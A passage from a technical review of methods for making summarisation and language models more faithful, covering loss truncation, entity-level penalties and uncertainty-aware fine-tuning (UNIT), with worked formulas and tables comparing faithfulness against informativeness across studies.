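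This is probably because sorting references by coverage also sorts them by quality. An unsupported word is usually missing from the source, so references with many such words have low coverage and fall into the first two groups. The control models therefore benefit from cleaner data as well as from copying. On WikiHow they also learn to write shorter outputs, since references in the quarter with the most copying average 5.5 words, against 7.6 in the quarter with the least. Whatever the reason, neither method clearly beat a crude filter based on word overlap.

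The selector in the last row, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, shows that the curve isn't a hard limit. All four control models summarise the article, a classifier fine-tuned on the human votes scores the summaries, and the selector picks the least copied one that passes a threshold. It scored 2.5 points above the curve on Gigaword and 1.2 on WikiHow while copying less than the ordinary model. The method requires running four summarisers and a classifier for every article.

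Copying also distorts automatic evaluation. On Gigaword, models that copied more scored higher on three faithfulness measures, including Goyal and Durrett's detector. Goyal and colleagues found a similar link across datasets, where error rates rose roughly in proportion to the amount of rewording. XSum is a partial exception, because the errors that BART learned late in training there weren't a consequence of rewording. This may be why dropping high-loss tokens reduced those errors without increasing copying.

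### True details that the source lacks

By Cao and colleagues' count, about 30% of the entities in BART's XSum summaries were not supported by the article, and 51% of those were factually correct. A method that removes every unsupported entity therefore removes about one correct detail for each false one.

Cao and colleagues tried to penalise only the false entities. Their classifier uses an entity's probability given the rest of the summary, its probability given the article as well, and whether it appears in the article. False entities tend to have low probabilities in both cases. The classifier gives a new entity the most common label among the 20 most similar labelled entities.

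They then trained on the XSum references with a weight for each token:

$$w_t = p_t \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's current probability for the token. The reward $r$ is −2 or −4 for an entity that the classifier labels false, and for any other token it is the probability given by an ordinarily trained model. Since the sum runs to the end of the summary, the rewards of later tokens can outweigh the penalty. With the national-news probabilities used earlier for the bridge summary, the rewards of the seven tokens after "Leeds" add up to 4.6. If the classifier labeled "Leeds" false, its sum would be 2.6 with the smaller penalty and 0.6 with the larger, compared with 4.7 with no penalty. So by this formula training would still push the model towards "Leeds", but less strongly. The weight becomes negative mainly for false entities near the end of a summary.

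The first column of results comes from a version of Goyal and Durrett's detector, which was not used to set the weights. Rewording is the share of two-word sequences that don't occur in the article.

| Training on XSum | Detector score (higher is better) | Rewording | ROUGE-L | Entities not found in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 34.6 | 74.5% | 37.3 | 42.0% |
| Loss truncation, 30% dropped | 36.4 | 73.4% | 36.0 | 41.3% |
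| Loss truncation, 70% dropped | 38.8 | 73.2% | 34.8 | 40.6% |
| Penalty of 2 | 37.3 | 74.9% | 36.2 | 37.2% |
| Penalty of 4 | 40.8 | 74.1% | 34.9 | 32.8% |

At a similar ROUGE-L, the penalty gave a better detector score than loss truncation, and its outputs contained more rewording. Cao and colleagues also report that true but unsupported entities rose from 21.4% to 24.0% with the smaller penalty. This is weak evidence, because the classifier that produced these figures also set the penalties. In a test on labelled entities, only 61% of those it classified as true but unsupported actually were, and it recognised only 56% of the false ones.

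Whether to penalise true additions to the source depends first on what the output is for. Someone reading a summary of a contract or a patient's record needs to know what the document says, and adding a true fact from elsewhere misrepresents it. Someone reading a news summary may be glad to learn who Mr Juncker is, even if the article doesn't say.

Whether to suppress additions also depends on how often they are right. BART's are right 51% of the time, so they help on average only if a false detail does no more harm than a true one does good. In most uses a wrong name or number does far more harm, so suppressing all additions is better than allowing all of them for a model of that quality. A milder rule could make sense for a more knowledgeable model.

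The two kinds of addition also differ in what a model can learn from them. Juncker's job recurs in many articles, so a model can learn it and apply it correctly, whereas training on "Leeds" teaches it only to guess. But learned facts can become outdated. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that still added the title to a later story would be wrong.

### Removing what the model doesn't know

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off directly in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Their models answer from memory, so the study concerns factuality. Their method removes whole claims instead of weighting tokens, but it resembles loss truncation in excluding from training content to which the model assigns low probability.

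Their measure of uncertainty avoids one weakness of the plain loss, which is high whenever a sentence could have been worded differently. At each token of a claim, they take the model's most probable alternatives. A second model decides whether each alternative keeps the claim's meaning, contradicts it or does neither. The token's score is

$$\frac{\text{probability of alternatives that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it}}$$

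and the claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores. Take the claim that Paris has 2 million inhabitants. Suppose that at the number the model gives "2" and "two" a total of 0.40, other numbers 0.40, and openings such as "about" 0.20. The score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. The 0.20 drops out because it reflects a choice of wording, not doubt about the population.

Both versions of the method treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training data as unfamiliar. UNIT-cut removes those claims and has a language model rewrite each answer from the remaining ones. If none remain, the answer becomes an apology. UNIT-ref keeps the original answer and appends a list of the uncertain claims.

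Wu, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two models on eight mixtures of human-written answers, then prompted them for 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of lesser-known subjects. They measured truthfulness as the share of an answer's claims that a fact-checking system could verify. For informativeness, they told GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and ignore whether the content was true. The table shows the average change from UNIT-cut across the eight mixtures, in points.

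| Model | Task | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | biographies | +14.6 | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | other subjects | +9.9 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | biographies | +8.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | other subjects | +2.8 | +4.1 |

Truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons. Llama's informativeness fell in every one of its comparisons, by 5.6 to 17.5 points, while Qwen's rose in 11 of 16. The paper pools the two models and reports a significant loss of informativeness (p of about 0.002), which hides this difference.

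Part of Llama's gain in truthfulness may come from making fewer claims. Truthfulness is the share of claims that are true, so an answer with three well-known facts scores higher than one with ten claims of which eight are true. A control that removed a random quarter of the claims would have been useful, but the main experiments don't include one.

UNIT-ref was meant to avoid trading informativeness for truthfulness by leaving the answer alone and warning the reader about doubtful claims. The answers didn't change significantly in truthfulness or informativeness, but the warnings were poor. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, was between 50.5% and 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Even flagging claims directly by the uncertainty score, with the best possible threshold, reached only 57% to 66%.

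### The studies side by side

The next table lists the main results for loss weighting and closely related methods. Changes are in points unless marked otherwise, and are relative to ordinary training, except in the rows for claim-level feedback and BALTO, which compare with the model before that training. "Not measured" means the main results don't include that figure.

| Study and method | Faithfulness or factuality | Length | Recall, overlap or informativeness |
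|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett, detector mask, XSum | human score +9.1 | not measured | not measured |
| Wan and Bansal, same mask, XSum | human rating +7.3 | not measured | informativeness +0.4, ROUGE-L −2.0 |
| Ladhak and colleagues, same mask, Gigaword | human score +3.0 | not measured | informativeness not measured; coverage +2.1 |
| Ladhak and colleagues, loss truncation, Gigaword | human score +3.8 | not measured | informativeness not measured; coverage +3.4 |
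| Ji and colleagues (TaiLr), loss truncation, stories | not measured | −25% | not measured |
| Flores and Cohan, truncation on entity loss, Cochrane | outputs with an unsupported entity −48.7 | not measured | ROUGE-L −22.9 |
| Goyal and colleagues, token truncation, XSum | fewer errors (plot only) | not measured | ROUGE about level |
| Cao and colleagues, penalty of 2, XSum | detector score +2.7 | not measured | ROUGE-L −1.1 |
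| Huang, Yan and colleagues, unlikelihood, Llama 3.1 8B | AlignScore +0.013 to +0.018 | not measured | not measured |
| Xu and colleagues, PRISM | HHEM +0.3 to +1.6 | not measured | not measured |
| Xing and colleagues, EFUF, LLaVA | human-judged hallucination rate −18 | not measured | informativeness −0.2 |
| Shen and colleagues, image-negative weights | CHAIR_S −3.0 to −8.2 | +1% to −5% | recall +0.1 to −1.9 |
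| Shen and colleagues, end-of-text method | CHAIR_S −3.6 to −35.2 | −11% to −58% | recall +0.1 to −20.2 |
| Wen and colleagues, claim-level feedback | correct statements +3.0 (Qwen), +4.7 (Llama) | not measured | number of correct facts −20% (Qwen), +36% (Llama) |
| Li and colleagues, BALTO, Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | faithful answers +58.0 | not measured | 71.1% of answers have at least as many claims as before |
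| Wu, Ni and colleagues, UNIT-cut, biographies | true claims +14.6 (Llama), +8.0 (Qwen) | not measured | informativeness −10.1 (Llama), −1.2 (Qwen) |

Several of the largest gains in faithfulness came with large drops on other measures. Truncation on entity loss halved ROUGE-L on Cochrane, the end-of-text method reduced PaliGemma's recall by a quarter, and UNIT-cut made Llama's answers clearly less informative. Methods that lower or reverse the weight of selected tokens, such as the detector mask, the image-negative weights and EFUF, mostly had smaller effects and did little harm to the qualities the researchers measured.

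A model can become more faithful without losing content. With claim-level feedback, Llama made more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones, and UNIT-cut often made Qwen both more truthful and more informative. In each study, however, the other model lost content under the same method, so results on one model don't reliably predict results on another.

The rows can't be ranked against each other because CHAIR_S, human ratings and AlignScore have no common scale, the methods started from models with very different error rates, and BALTO's 71.1% is not a change.

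Small changes in ROUGE are ambiguous because it also rewards words in the reference summary that the source doesn't support. When Goyal and colleagues trained BART on XSum, ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 a tenth of the way through training to 44.7 at the end, and factual errors rose too. So the losses of one or two points in the rows for Wan and Bansal and for Cao and colleagues don't necessarily mean that the models dropped useful content.

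Only three rows include length, and none of them is for summarisation, so it is still largely unknown how much of the improvement in summaries comes from writing less.
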